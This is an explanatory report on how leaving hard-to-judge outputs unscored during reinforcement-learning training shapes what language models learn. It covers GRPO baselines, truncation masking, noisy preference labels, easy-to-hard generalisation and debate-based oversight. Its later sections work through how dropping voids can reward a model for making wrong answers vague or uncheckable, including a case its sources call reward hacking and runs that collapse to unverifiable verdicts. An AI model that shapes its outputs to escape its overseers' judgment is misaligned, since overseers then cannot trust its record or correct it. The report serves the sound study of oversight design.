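# How leaving hard-to-judge cases unscored changes what an AI learns

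## What it means to void a case, and how scores train a model

In AI training, voiding an output means leaving it unscored because the overseer cannot confidently judge it. The overseer is the person, program or other AI model that grades the outputs. A voided output counts neither for nor against the model that produced it. Voiding may still change what the model learns to produce, because training makes a model produce more of whatever scores well, and voiding affects which outputs receive a score.

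Suppose a model summarises ten research papers and an overseer grades each summary 1 if it is accurate and 0 if it is not. The overseer checks six summaries against the papers and finds four accurate and two inaccurate. Of the remaining four, two cover papers in a branch of mathematics that the overseer does not know, and two make claims so vague that no passage in the paper would confirm or refute them. The overseer gives these four no score.

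The six graded summaries are resolved cases, and the four blanks are void. The resolution rate, p, is the share of outputs that the overseer resolves, here 6/10 or 0.6. The resolved score, q, is the average score of the resolved cases, here 4/6 or about 0.67. The true accuracy of all ten summaries could be anywhere from 0.4, if all four blanks are inaccurate, to 0.8, if all four are accurate. Anyone who quotes 0.67 as the model's accuracy is assuming that the void summaries are accurate about as often as the resolved ones.

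Resolution rates well below 1 are common even with careful graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a study of automated grading, two trained annotators scored each model response from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. The study averaged scores that were one point apart and excluded the 17% of cases where the gap was two points or more, so the resolution rate p was about 0.83. These exclusions did not influence any model's behaviour because the study was only analysing data, but in training, the same exclusions would affect what the model writes next.

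### How scores change a model

A language model has no single fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible output, and each run draws one of them. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The trainer samples some outputs, obtains a score for each, compares each score with a reference level called the baseline, and then changes the model's internal weights so that outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it less likely. In symbols, an output y with score r moves the weights by an amount proportional to

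(r − b) × ∇ log π(y)

Here b is the baseline, π(y) is the probability the model gives to y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which changing the weights raises this probability fastest. The sign and size of r − b, called the advantage, determine whether y becomes more or less likely and by how much. Methods built on this rule are called policy-gradient methods, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing outputs.

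The baseline reduces noise. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as a reference point around which the trainer centres the rewards. Without one, if scores run from 0 to 1, no output would ever receive a downward push. Good outputs would still become more likely in the long run because their upward pushes are larger, but any one batch of samples could produce erratic updates. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on which output the model drew. This is because the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, so an equal push on every output cancels out on average.

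Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second model to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less computing power. In GRPO, the trainer samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. This average estimates how well the model usually does on that prompt, so an output that scores above it is better than usual for that model.

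An overseer might score four summaries of one paper 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, this time using the whole range from 0 to 1. The baseline is the average, 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes the first summary more likely and the last two less likely. It doesn't push the second in either direction, because that summary scored exactly the baseline. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 0.19 here, which gives roughly +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. The division puts prompts with widely spread scores and prompts with tightly bunched scores on a common scale without changing any signs. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a summary receives that summary's advantage, so training makes even a good sentence less likely if it appears in a summary that scored below the baseline. Real groups are often larger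 than four, and the *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 outputs for each question.

GRPO compares each output's score with the group's average, so a group whose outputs all score the same teaches the model nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the frequency of such groups, when scores are simply right or wrong, as s^G + (1 − s)^G, where s is the chance of success on each attempt and G is the number of attempts. For a model that succeeds nine times in ten and a group of four, about 66% of groups provide no training signal. Voiding can have the same effect. If the overseer scores one summary out of four and removes the other three entirely, the remaining summary's score is the group's average. Its advantage is therefore zero, and the group contributes nothing to training, however good or bad that summary was.

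### Scoring outputs directly, or through a reward model

So far, the score has come directly from the overseer. That works when grading takes little effort, especially when a program can do it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, from training against a learned judge. The learned judge is a reward model, which trains on overseers' judgments and then scores outputs in the overseers' place.

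In the usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, people look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model assigns each output a number, and the trainer adjusts the model until the gap between the two numbers predicts the recorded preference. Under the standard formula, the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two outputs score the same, the odds are even. If A scores one point higher, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can grade far more outputs than people have time to read.

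The effect of a void therefore depends on what does the scoring. If the overseer scores outputs directly, the voided output is left out of the update to the model, whereas if a reward model does the scoring, the voided case is left out of the data used to train the reward model. A standard reward model still returns a number for any text, including the kind its overseers could not assess. Lambert gives a small example in which trainers cap the length of outputs to save computing time. If a model regularly reaches the cap, the reward model has to rate answers that stop in the middle, and its scores become unpredictable because such answers are unlike the text it was trained on.

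### What an overseer can do with a case it cannot judge

Voiding is one option among several:

- Drop the output from the training update, which engineers also call masking; the evaluation in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) handled replies that broke off mid-derivation in a similar way, leaving them out of the results because four annotators could hardly agree on a label for them.
- Give it zero, the same score as a wrong answer, much as the annotation rules in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) counted refusals and garbled text as incorrect.
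- Penalise it with a deduction set in advance, which is the remedy Lambert describes for answers that run past the length cap.
- Force a guess, as in the instructions to the AI judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which allow a verdict for assistant A or for assistant B and nothing else.
- Let a reward model fill in the score, on the strength of what it learned from cases that overseers could judge.
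- Pay for a deeper check, such as a second expert or a full replication; where chance alone selects the cases for it, whatever the output looks like, the check is a random audit.

Dropping comes in two versions, which differ in whether the dropped cases count toward the baseline, the group's average score. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared both while training models to solve mathematics problems. Their hard cases were truncated responses, which hit the length limit before giving an answer and so left no answer to check. In one version, the truncated responses were left out of the group's average. In the other, they counted in the average as zeros, but the model was not pushed toward or away from them.

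Suppose the overseer in the earlier example cannot judge the fourth summary. The other three still score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Under the first version, the baseline is their mean, 0.67, so the summary that scored 0.6 is below the baseline and becomes less likely. Under the second version, the baseline is 0.5, so the same summary becomes more likely. The fourth summary gets an advantage of zero either way, the same as if it had scored at the baseline. One of the main objections to voiding starts from this fact. If the overseer scores the fourth summary zero instead of voiding it, the baseline is again 0.5, but that summary gets an advantage of −0.5.

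### Who decides whether a case can be judged

The four blank summaries at the start were blank for different reasons. For two of them, the overseer did not know the mathematics in the paper and could not have judged the summary however the model worded it. In GRPO, all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so if the task itself makes judging impossible, the whole group is void. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, but comparisons within other groups are unaffected.

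The two loose summaries, by contrast, went void because of how the model wrote them. The overseer could have checked a precise summary of either paper. A single group can therefore contain some outputs that the overseer resolves and some that go void, and how training treats the voids helps determine which kind the model learns to produce more often.

Truncated responses belong here too, because a model can often answer the same problem in fewer or more words. He and colleagues began one run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and at first roughly 40% of responses hit it. They scored these responses as zero, and they show that average accuracy then equals the share of responses that finish times the accuracy among those that finish, or p × q in the terms used here. (For the ten summaries it would be 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.4.) Training can raise the product by making more responses finish or by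 making the finished ones better, and one can improve without the other. An overseer who drops the truncated responses from both the average and the update removes the direct reward for finishing. He and colleagues tried masking for this purpose.

Length is a crude way for an output to escape judgment. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a way that depends on the content of the answer. A model reads a short Python function and says whether it is buggy or correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can run that input to check the claim. If it answers "correct", no ordinary test can confirm the answer, because a function can pass any number of tests and still have a bug they miss. So when the function is buggy, the model can either attempt a claim that a checker may refute or falsely answer "correct", which the checker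 cannot catch. Bottman and Oblomkov do not void "correct" answers, but give them a fixed reward without checking them. The model's choice is still relevant to voiding, because what it writes determines whether anyone can grade it.

The dispute over voiding is largely about cases like these. Training changes a model's outputs but not the tasks it is given, so if the task alone determines whether the overseer can judge, p is constant on a given set of prompts, and the model can't learn to change it however voids are treated. If the output also affects whether the overseer can judge, training can raise or lower p, even if the model has no intention of avoiding scrutiny. This happens if training favors vaguer or longer outputs, on average, over the alternatives.

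The two situations can overlap. An AI agent that picks its own subproblems is choosing its tasks through its outputs, and it might come to pick more of those that nobody can grade. Voiding can also do harm when the task is what makes a case hard to judge. A reward model that never saw a judged summary of a paper in that unfamiliar branch of mathematics will still score such summaries, and its overseer can't tell if the scores are wrong.

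## The case for voiding: a bad judgment is worse than none

An overseer who does not void a hard-to-judge case must score it, and defenders of voiding argue that any score can do damage. A random guess adds noise because it makes outputs more or less likely for no reason, and these errors cancel only over many samples. A default score adds bias. For example, giving every unfinished response a zero makes all such responses less likely, including those that were going well. A guess based on a misleading cue, such as a confident tone, also adds bias because it rewards the cue. Defenders also claim that a model trained only on cases people can judge will often do well on the others.

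### Truncated responses

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. A program scored a correct final answer 1 and anything else −1, and truncated responses also received a penalty by default. Yu and colleagues objected that this can penalize sound reasoning solely for its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. For a similar reason, He and colleagues tried masking because the default score may introduce bias.

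Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two reach the right answer, one gives a wrong answer, and the fourth hits the length limit two lines before it would have reached the right answer. The scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which average 0. The fourth attempt therefore has the same advantage as the wrong one, −1, and training makes every step in it less likely, including the correct ones. Dropping the fourth attempt from training avoids penalizing those correct steps.

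Yu and colleagues call this remedy overlong filtering. On AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, adding filtering to plain GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, averaged over 32 runs of the test. They also report that filtering made training significantly more stable. They then added four other techniques one at a time, which brought accuracy to 50%. Only one of the four produced a larger gain than filtering, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which they were added.

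One of the later additions was a length penalty. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Adding it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. Yu and colleagues objected to punishing a response as wrong just because it was long, but they still found it useful to discourage length.

Later tests suggest that the benefit of dropping depends on how tight the limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared dropping with penalising as the limit rose over successive stages of training. Dropping helped at 8,000 tokens, where He and colleagues had seen no clear benefit. At 32,000 tokens, penalising produced the better model, especially on coding, even though its outputs were shorter. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that dropping helped substantially at 8,000 tokens, and it reports that under higher limits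 dropping mainly removes unproductive responses.

A likely explanation is that a tight limit cuts off a lot of sound work. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which truncated about a tenth of responses early in training, and it notes that a checker can't reliably reward a truncated response even if the partial reasoning is useful. Under a generous limit, an unfinished response has more often gone wrong, for example by repeating itself, so dropping it usually discards a correct penalty.

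*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of truncated response while training coding models. It dropped truncated responses only if they contained no incorrect answer and did not repeat themselves. This made training more stable than dropping all truncated responses or none, and final performance was higher. Dropping all of them made performance rise quickly and then decline, and made outputs grow longer sooner. These results support voiding responses about which the overseer has no evidence, but not every response that lacks a final answer.

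### Ties and disputed comparisons

Reward models raise a similar problem, because people often disagree about which of two outputs is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time and that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Some datasets let people declare a tie. According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), one dataset of image comparisons has 511,840 pairs with a winner and 71,907 ties, so about 12% of the pairs are ties.

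The share of bad labels varies widely from one dataset to another. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool that flags probable labelling errors on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These are estimates, since nobody has the true labels. Pan and colleagues also show why such errors matter. If ρ is the probability that a label is wrong, the expected loss, which training tries to minimise, is

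(1 − ρ) × (loss against the true label) + ρ × (loss against a wrong label)

A reward model therefore gets better at predicting the errors as well as the truth, and when ρ is high, the errors dominate. If output A is better than B, the standard preference formula from the previous section gives a best-fitting gap between their scores of about 2.9 when 5% of the labels are wrong, but only about 0.4 when 40% are wrong. Once more than half the labels are wrong, the reward model learns that B is better.

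Wang and colleagues measured the damage on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, then averaged the gap between the models' scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, this average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the human label. Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by average gap into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The two groups with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than chance on held-out comparisons. The next two produced models near chance, and the other six produced clearly useful ones.

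For the lowest groups, then, leaving the labels out is better than using them unchanged. But when Wang and colleagues instead reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, reward models trained on them also improved. Those pairs therefore did contain information, and an overseer who voids a pair gives up the chance to correct it.

Other experiments also suggest that ambiguous pairs make poor training data. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used simulated data in which the true rewards were known, and varied the share of ambiguous comparisons, where the odds between the two options were close to even, from 10% to 80%. As that share rose, the resulting reward model led to worse choices. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned faster and generalised better from clear preferences than from ambiguous ones.

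Pan and colleagues built the exclusion into training. Their method fits only a set share of the data and leaves out examples whose labels clash with those of similar texts. It beat earlier methods on several benchmarks, but their mathematical guarantee for this version covers only the examples the method keeps.

Filtering of this kind is now common. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from documents, removes overly difficult pairs before direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One reason the paper gives is that when two responses are close in quality, the updates for the preferred and rejected responses become similar, which impairs learning. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) confirms that difficult pairs slow training and weaken results under ordinary DPO, but argues that they remain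 informative if the trainer handles them differently.

A trainer can also discard too much. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested two ways of filtering pairs by how much their scores differed. The choice of method made almost no difference when 20% or 40% of the pairs were discarded. When 90% were discarded, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks, which suggests that some of the closer pairs were worth keeping.

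### When dropping does no harm

Dropping hard-to-judge cases leaves the model with less training data, which is a drawback even if every dropped label would have been bad. Defenders reply that this is the only drawback if the overseer's ability to judge an output is unrelated to the output's quality and the model has no influence over that ability.

Let J be 1 if the overseer resolves an output and 0 if the trainer drops it. The average update is then the average of J × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y). If J is a matter of chance that has nothing to do with the output, its average value is the resolution rate p, and p can come out in front:

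average update with dropping = p × average update with every output scored

The direction of training is unchanged and each step is smaller by the factor p, which the trainer can offset with more samples.

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of one paper, and 60 are accurate. If the overseer scores them all, the baseline is 0.6, so each accurate summary gets an advantage of +0.4 and each inaccurate one gets −0.6. Now suppose the overseer has time to score only 50, chosen at random, and finds 30 accurate and 20 inaccurate. The baseline and the advantages stay the same, but only half as many summaries get an advantage.

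Giving the other 50 summaries a zero would lower the baseline to 0.3. The accurate summaries that the overseer read would get +0.7, and the rest, including 30 accurate ones that nobody read, would get −0.3. On average, an accurate summary would get +0.2 and an inaccurate one −0.3. Dropping the 50 summaries gives the same averages if each dropped summary counts as zero advantage. So when chance alone decides which cases go unjudged, a default zero is noisier than dropping but no more biased.

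The bias that Yu and colleagues describe arises because truncation affects long responses rather than a random sample, so penalizing truncated responses by default makes long responses less likely. But dropping truncated responses does not meet the two conditions either, because the model influences the length of its responses. The resolution rate then depends on the output and can't be factored out of the average.

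The conditions are easier to meet when the task alone determines whether the overseer can judge, as with the papers in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But the model then gets no direct training on that branch, so voiding can produce a good model there only if what the model learns elsewhere carries over.

### Learning from easy cases

Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it with school and college science questions, general-knowledge questions and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by several measures of how hard people find them, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave a model either easy or hard examples with answers and tested it only on hard questions. In some runs they put about ten examples in the prompt,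 and in others they trained the model, or a small classifier on top of it, on 160 examples.

Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples provide:

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would have given 80% of the improvement that the hard ones gave. For Llama-2-70b, an open model, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model gained in earlier training, however hard the question is.

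One experiment by Hase and colleagues compares a bad judgment with none almost directly. People make more mistakes when labelling hard questions, so the researchers added errors to the hard labels at twice the rate of the easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. Such error rates are realistic, since people with or pursuing doctorates can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

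The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit of college-level examples, and third-grade examples 57%.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the use of a reward model in place of the overseer on hard cases. The tasks were competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The reward model, which judges each step of a solution, learned only from levels 1 to 3. It then scored a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts at problems from all five levels. With this scoring, the model reached 34.0% accuracy on a test of 500 problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on all levels.

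Most of that gain came on the easier problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. With a different training method, iterative DPO, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them to 10.7%. The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Trained only on introductory coding problems, it picked the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model, which raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

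Newer results are less encouraging when the gap in difficulty is large. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated each question's difficulty by how well thousands of language models had answered it. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. On one broad knowledge test, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions but much worse on those from about the middle of the scale upward. Across the datasets, models trained far from the test level sometimes did worse than they did without that training.

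Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from different meanings of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between how hard questions are for people and how hard they are for models. Overseers void the cases they cannot judge, so when the overseers are human, difficulty for people is the more relevant measure. It is still only a proxy, because a problem can be hard to solve but easy to check.

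The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate model answers, while *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems about networks of points and links, training on small networks and testing on larger ones. Every method except plain imitation improved results on the larger networks, and GRPO improved them most. But when the test posed the same procedure in another form, training on one form alone barely helped or made results worse. Training may therefore help less with cases that differ in kind from the judged ones than with cases that are merely harder.

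A varied training set generally does better still. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained to imitate a stronger model on only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from easy cases. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting true answers out of a model without labels for the task itself. Some methods used no labels at all. Another trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while the model compared the sizes of numbers, then used it to judge solutions to word problems. When the researchers added a line saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation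 or verb tense reduced accuracy much less.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics with political value statements that have no correct answer. Every method was about as confident on these as on the mathematics, so confidence did not reliably show which cases a method was unable to judge. The classifier trained on easy cases had one clear success, which was separating malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a larger model, it did this better than every label-free method when nearly all the training commands were safe.

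None of these experiments tests whether a model would learn to make its answers hard to judge to avoid being scored, which matters for voiding. The researchers decided in advance which questions came with labels, so a model could not move a question into the unjudged set by giving a vague or long answer. The researchers also needed answer keys for their hard questions to measure success, and Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems.

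### Debates that avoid the judges' mistakes

In debate, a proposed form of oversight, two AI systems argue about a claim too complex for a person to check. They break it down until the dispute depends on questions small enough for a person to answer, so the systems affect what people have to judge. The result is unreliable if people are consistently wrong about some of those questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposes rules meant to stop a debate from depending on those wrong answers.

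Irving assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as suspect. Whenever the debate reaches a suspect question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument holds up no matter which fraction ε of the human answers is wrong.

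Like voiding, this removes the overseer's least reliable judgments from the decision, but it also settles the suspect questions in Bob's favour, which voiding does not, so Alice cannot win by resting the argument on them.

The rules depend on what "a fraction of all questions" means. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that come up once debaters have trained to win. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely face and usually get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection.

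In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers. Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive the rules. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 possible questions, Bob may mark 100 of them, which could include every question relevant to the claim. Dai's own example was a debate over whether a particular computer program ever stops running, where the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

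Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. The first is to estimate ε roughly by comparing ordinary answers with those from larger teams with more expertise and time, which can be more accurate in some cases. This requires knowing which distribution of questions to measure ε on, and Irving conceded that this is hard to know. It also helps only where more people, expertise or time can produce better answers. The second is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving said that this "isn't amazing" and that it sets ε by what is competitive instead of by what is safe. It finds the most human error that the debates can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

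## The case that voiding rewards unresolved failures

A voided output has an advantage over a penalised one, because training makes the penalised output less likely and the voided one neither more nor less likely. If wrong answers are voided more often than right ones, some of them escape correction, and training may come to favour ways of failing that the overseer cannot judge. The strength of this pressure, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the trainer treats voids.

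### What training maximises

If a model's outputs on a single prompt resolve with probability p and score q on average when they do, and a void scores zero, the model's average score is p × q. He and colleagues derived this product for truncated responses. The extension to dropped cases below is this report's own derivation. It follows the average update over many samples and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its clipping, which limits how far a round of updates can change a token's probability.

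The argument starts from a calculus identity, ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses to compare several training methods. If every output y earns a fixed score F(y), the identity implies that the average of F(y) × ∇ log π(y) over the model's outputs equals ∇(average of F), the direction in which changing the weights raises the average score fastest.

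When a void scores zero, F(y) is J × r, where J is again 1 for a resolved output and 0 for a void. Its average is p × q, so the product rule gives

average update = ∇(pq) = p∇q + q∇p

The term p∇q improves the resolved outputs, and q∇p makes more outputs resolve. Subtracting a baseline from every output's reward, voids included, leaves the average update unchanged. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that this holds even if the baseline is random or comes from the other outputs in the group, as long as it is independent of the output it is compared with. GRPO's group average includes the output itself, but this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G outputs.

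Dropping breaks the guarantee, because the trainer now subtracts the baseline only from the outputs that resolve. The update is the average of J × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y). The J × r part gives ∇(pq), as before. The J × b part gives b∇p, because the average of J is p and the trainer holds b fixed during the update. Subtracting one from the other leaves

average update = p∇q + (q − b)∇p

*FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training software agents, has a related problem. It gives the agent another attempt only after a failure, and it leaves attempts that never took place out of both the baseline and the update. The paper acknowledges that the usual guarantee of an unbiased update does not hold here, because earlier outcomes determine which attempts are compared.

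### A dropped case is worth the baseline

If the trainer instead keeps the voids and gives each one a fixed score v, the average score is pq + (1 − p)v, and its gradient is p∇q + (q − v)∇p. This is the same as the formula for dropping, with v in place of b. Dropping an output therefore has the same average effect as scoring it at the baseline b.

If the trainer leaves voids out of the baseline, b equals q on average, so the second term disappears and the update is p∇q. Training then rewards only a higher resolved score and does nothing to stop p from falling. In the earlier example, the three resolved summaries scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives them advantages of +0.23, −0.07 and −0.17 measured against their own mean. Because these advantages sum to zero, they give the model no net push toward outputs that resolve.

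If the trainer instead counts voids as zeros in the baseline, b equals pq and the update becomes

average update = p∇q + q(1 − p)∇p

Some pull toward resolution remains, but it is only 1 − p times as strong as when a void scores zero. That factor is the share of outputs that are void, so the pull has 40% of its full strength when 40% are void and 5% when 5% are. It is therefore weakest while voids are rare, which is when a habit of writing unjudgeable answers would be easiest to stop. He and colleagues left truncated responses out of the baseline and described the result as "a form of reward hacking".

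### When half the failures go void

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the overseer resolves them all. The resolution rate p is 1 and the resolved score q is 0.60. The model then changes how it writes, so that 20 of the 40 wrong answers become too vague to judge. The overseer now finds 60 right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 void. p has fallen to 0.8 and q has risen to 60/80, or 0.75, though no answer has improved.

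If voids and wrong answers both score zero, the average score stays at 0.60 after the change, so the model gains nothing. If the trainer instead drops voids and leaves them out of the baseline, training rewards the rise in q from 0.60 to 0.75. This can continue until the other 20 wrong answers are vague too. The overseer then sees a perfect record because every resolved answer is right, but the model is still wrong 40% of the time. With q at 1, all the advantages are zero, so training on this prompt stops.

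The change also raises the average score when wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a void 0, the average rises from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Trainers use this kind of scoring to encourage a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and in that case they intend the gain. But if the overseer also gives zero to anything too vague to judge, an evasive wrong answer scores the same as an honest admission of ignorance.

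### When good work is hard to check

Scoring a void as zero creates a different problem. Suppose a model can choose between a deep analysis, which is right 90% of the time, and a simple calculation, which is right 60% of the time. The overseer can always check the calculation but can resolve only half of the analyses. With zero for a void, the analysis averages 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the calculation averages 0.60, so training moves the model toward the less accurate method. The overseer would have to resolve more than two thirds of the analyses for that method to score higher.

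Dropping voids reverses the result. With a baseline of 0.6, each void counts as 0.6, so the analysis scores 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 and beats the calculation. This is an advantage only if the unresolved analyses are about as good as the resolved ones. Out of 100 analyses, the overseer finds 45 right and 5 wrong and leaves 50 void. If all 50 voids were wrong, the analysis would be right only 45% of the time, but the trainer would receive the same scores. Dropping voids would still rank the analysis above the calculation, while scoring them as zero would rank it below in both cases. Neither rule can distinguish excellent work that is hard to check from poor work whose failures mostly go unjudged.

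### Which outputs gain by going void

Both examples come down to one comparison. Partway through an output, the model can go on to state a conclusion that the overseer can check, or it can finish in a way that nobody can judge. Training favours whichever course has the higher expected value. If the baseline is 0.6 and the trainer drops voids, a checkable conclusion with a 20% chance of being right has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, while a void has an advantage of zero. Training pushes such conclusions out of judgment. A conclusion with a 90% chance of being right has an expected advantage of +0.3, so training pulls it into judgment. (A forecaster whose prediction counts only if someone acts on it faces a similar comparison.)

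The dividing line depends on what a void is worth:

| Treatment of voids | Value of a void | Outputs that gain by going void |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped and left out of the baseline | q | Those expected to score below q |
| Dropped but counted as zero in the baseline | p × q | Those expected to score below p × q |
| Scored 0, with wrong answers also at 0 | 0 | None |
| Scored 0, with wrong answers at −1 | 0 | Those more likely to be wrong than right |

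Counting voids as zeros in the baseline lowers the chance of success below which an answer gains by going void, but it doesn't remove that threshold. In the first example, after half the failures have gone void, p × q is still 0.60, so an answer that is certain to be wrong gains 0.60 by going void. Training therefore favors resolution on average while still pushing likely failures toward going void.

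Research on teaching models to abstain uses the same arithmetic. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and an abstention scores 0. Under Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 4.5 it is about 82%. *TIAR* (2026) objects that a penalty of 1 sets the same 50% threshold for every question, however hard it is for the model.

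Bottman and Oblomkov tested a version of the rule in which an uncheckable verdict earns a fixed reward. When a group contains both kinds of output, training on average favours the uncheckable verdict if the fixed reward exceeds the expected reward for a checkable attempt, which is the reward for success times the chance of success. They trained models in seven settings, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the checkable verdict on at most 20% of the cases that called for it. No run collapsed if the checkable attempt's expected reward started above the fixed reward. Most runs in which it started well below the fixed reward did collapse. Some in which it started slightly below recovered, because training improved the attempts quickly enough for their expected reward to overtake the fixed one.

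That escape is harder when the trainer drops voids, because a dropped case is worth the baseline, which rises as the resolved answers improve. In the first example, a void was worth 0.60 before the change and 0.75 after it. Outputs that are worse than the model's other attempts are therefore still worth more void than resolved, however good the model becomes overall.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found that two code models began reporting bugs in sound programs when the uncheckable verdict was worth too little. When the expected reward for a checkable attempt was three times that of the uncheckable verdict, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%. When it was twice as large, the shares were 79% and 78%. Each model had only one run at each level, but the results fit the argument that a low enough value for a void leads models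 to submit even mistaken claims for judgment.

### What GRPO's scaling changes

The derivation left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This division is fairly harmless when answers are simply right or wrong. Davis and Recht show that GRPO then approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of the chance of success, which rises with the chance of success. By the same reasoning, training on the resolved answers alone still raises q on each prompt, but weights the prompts differently.

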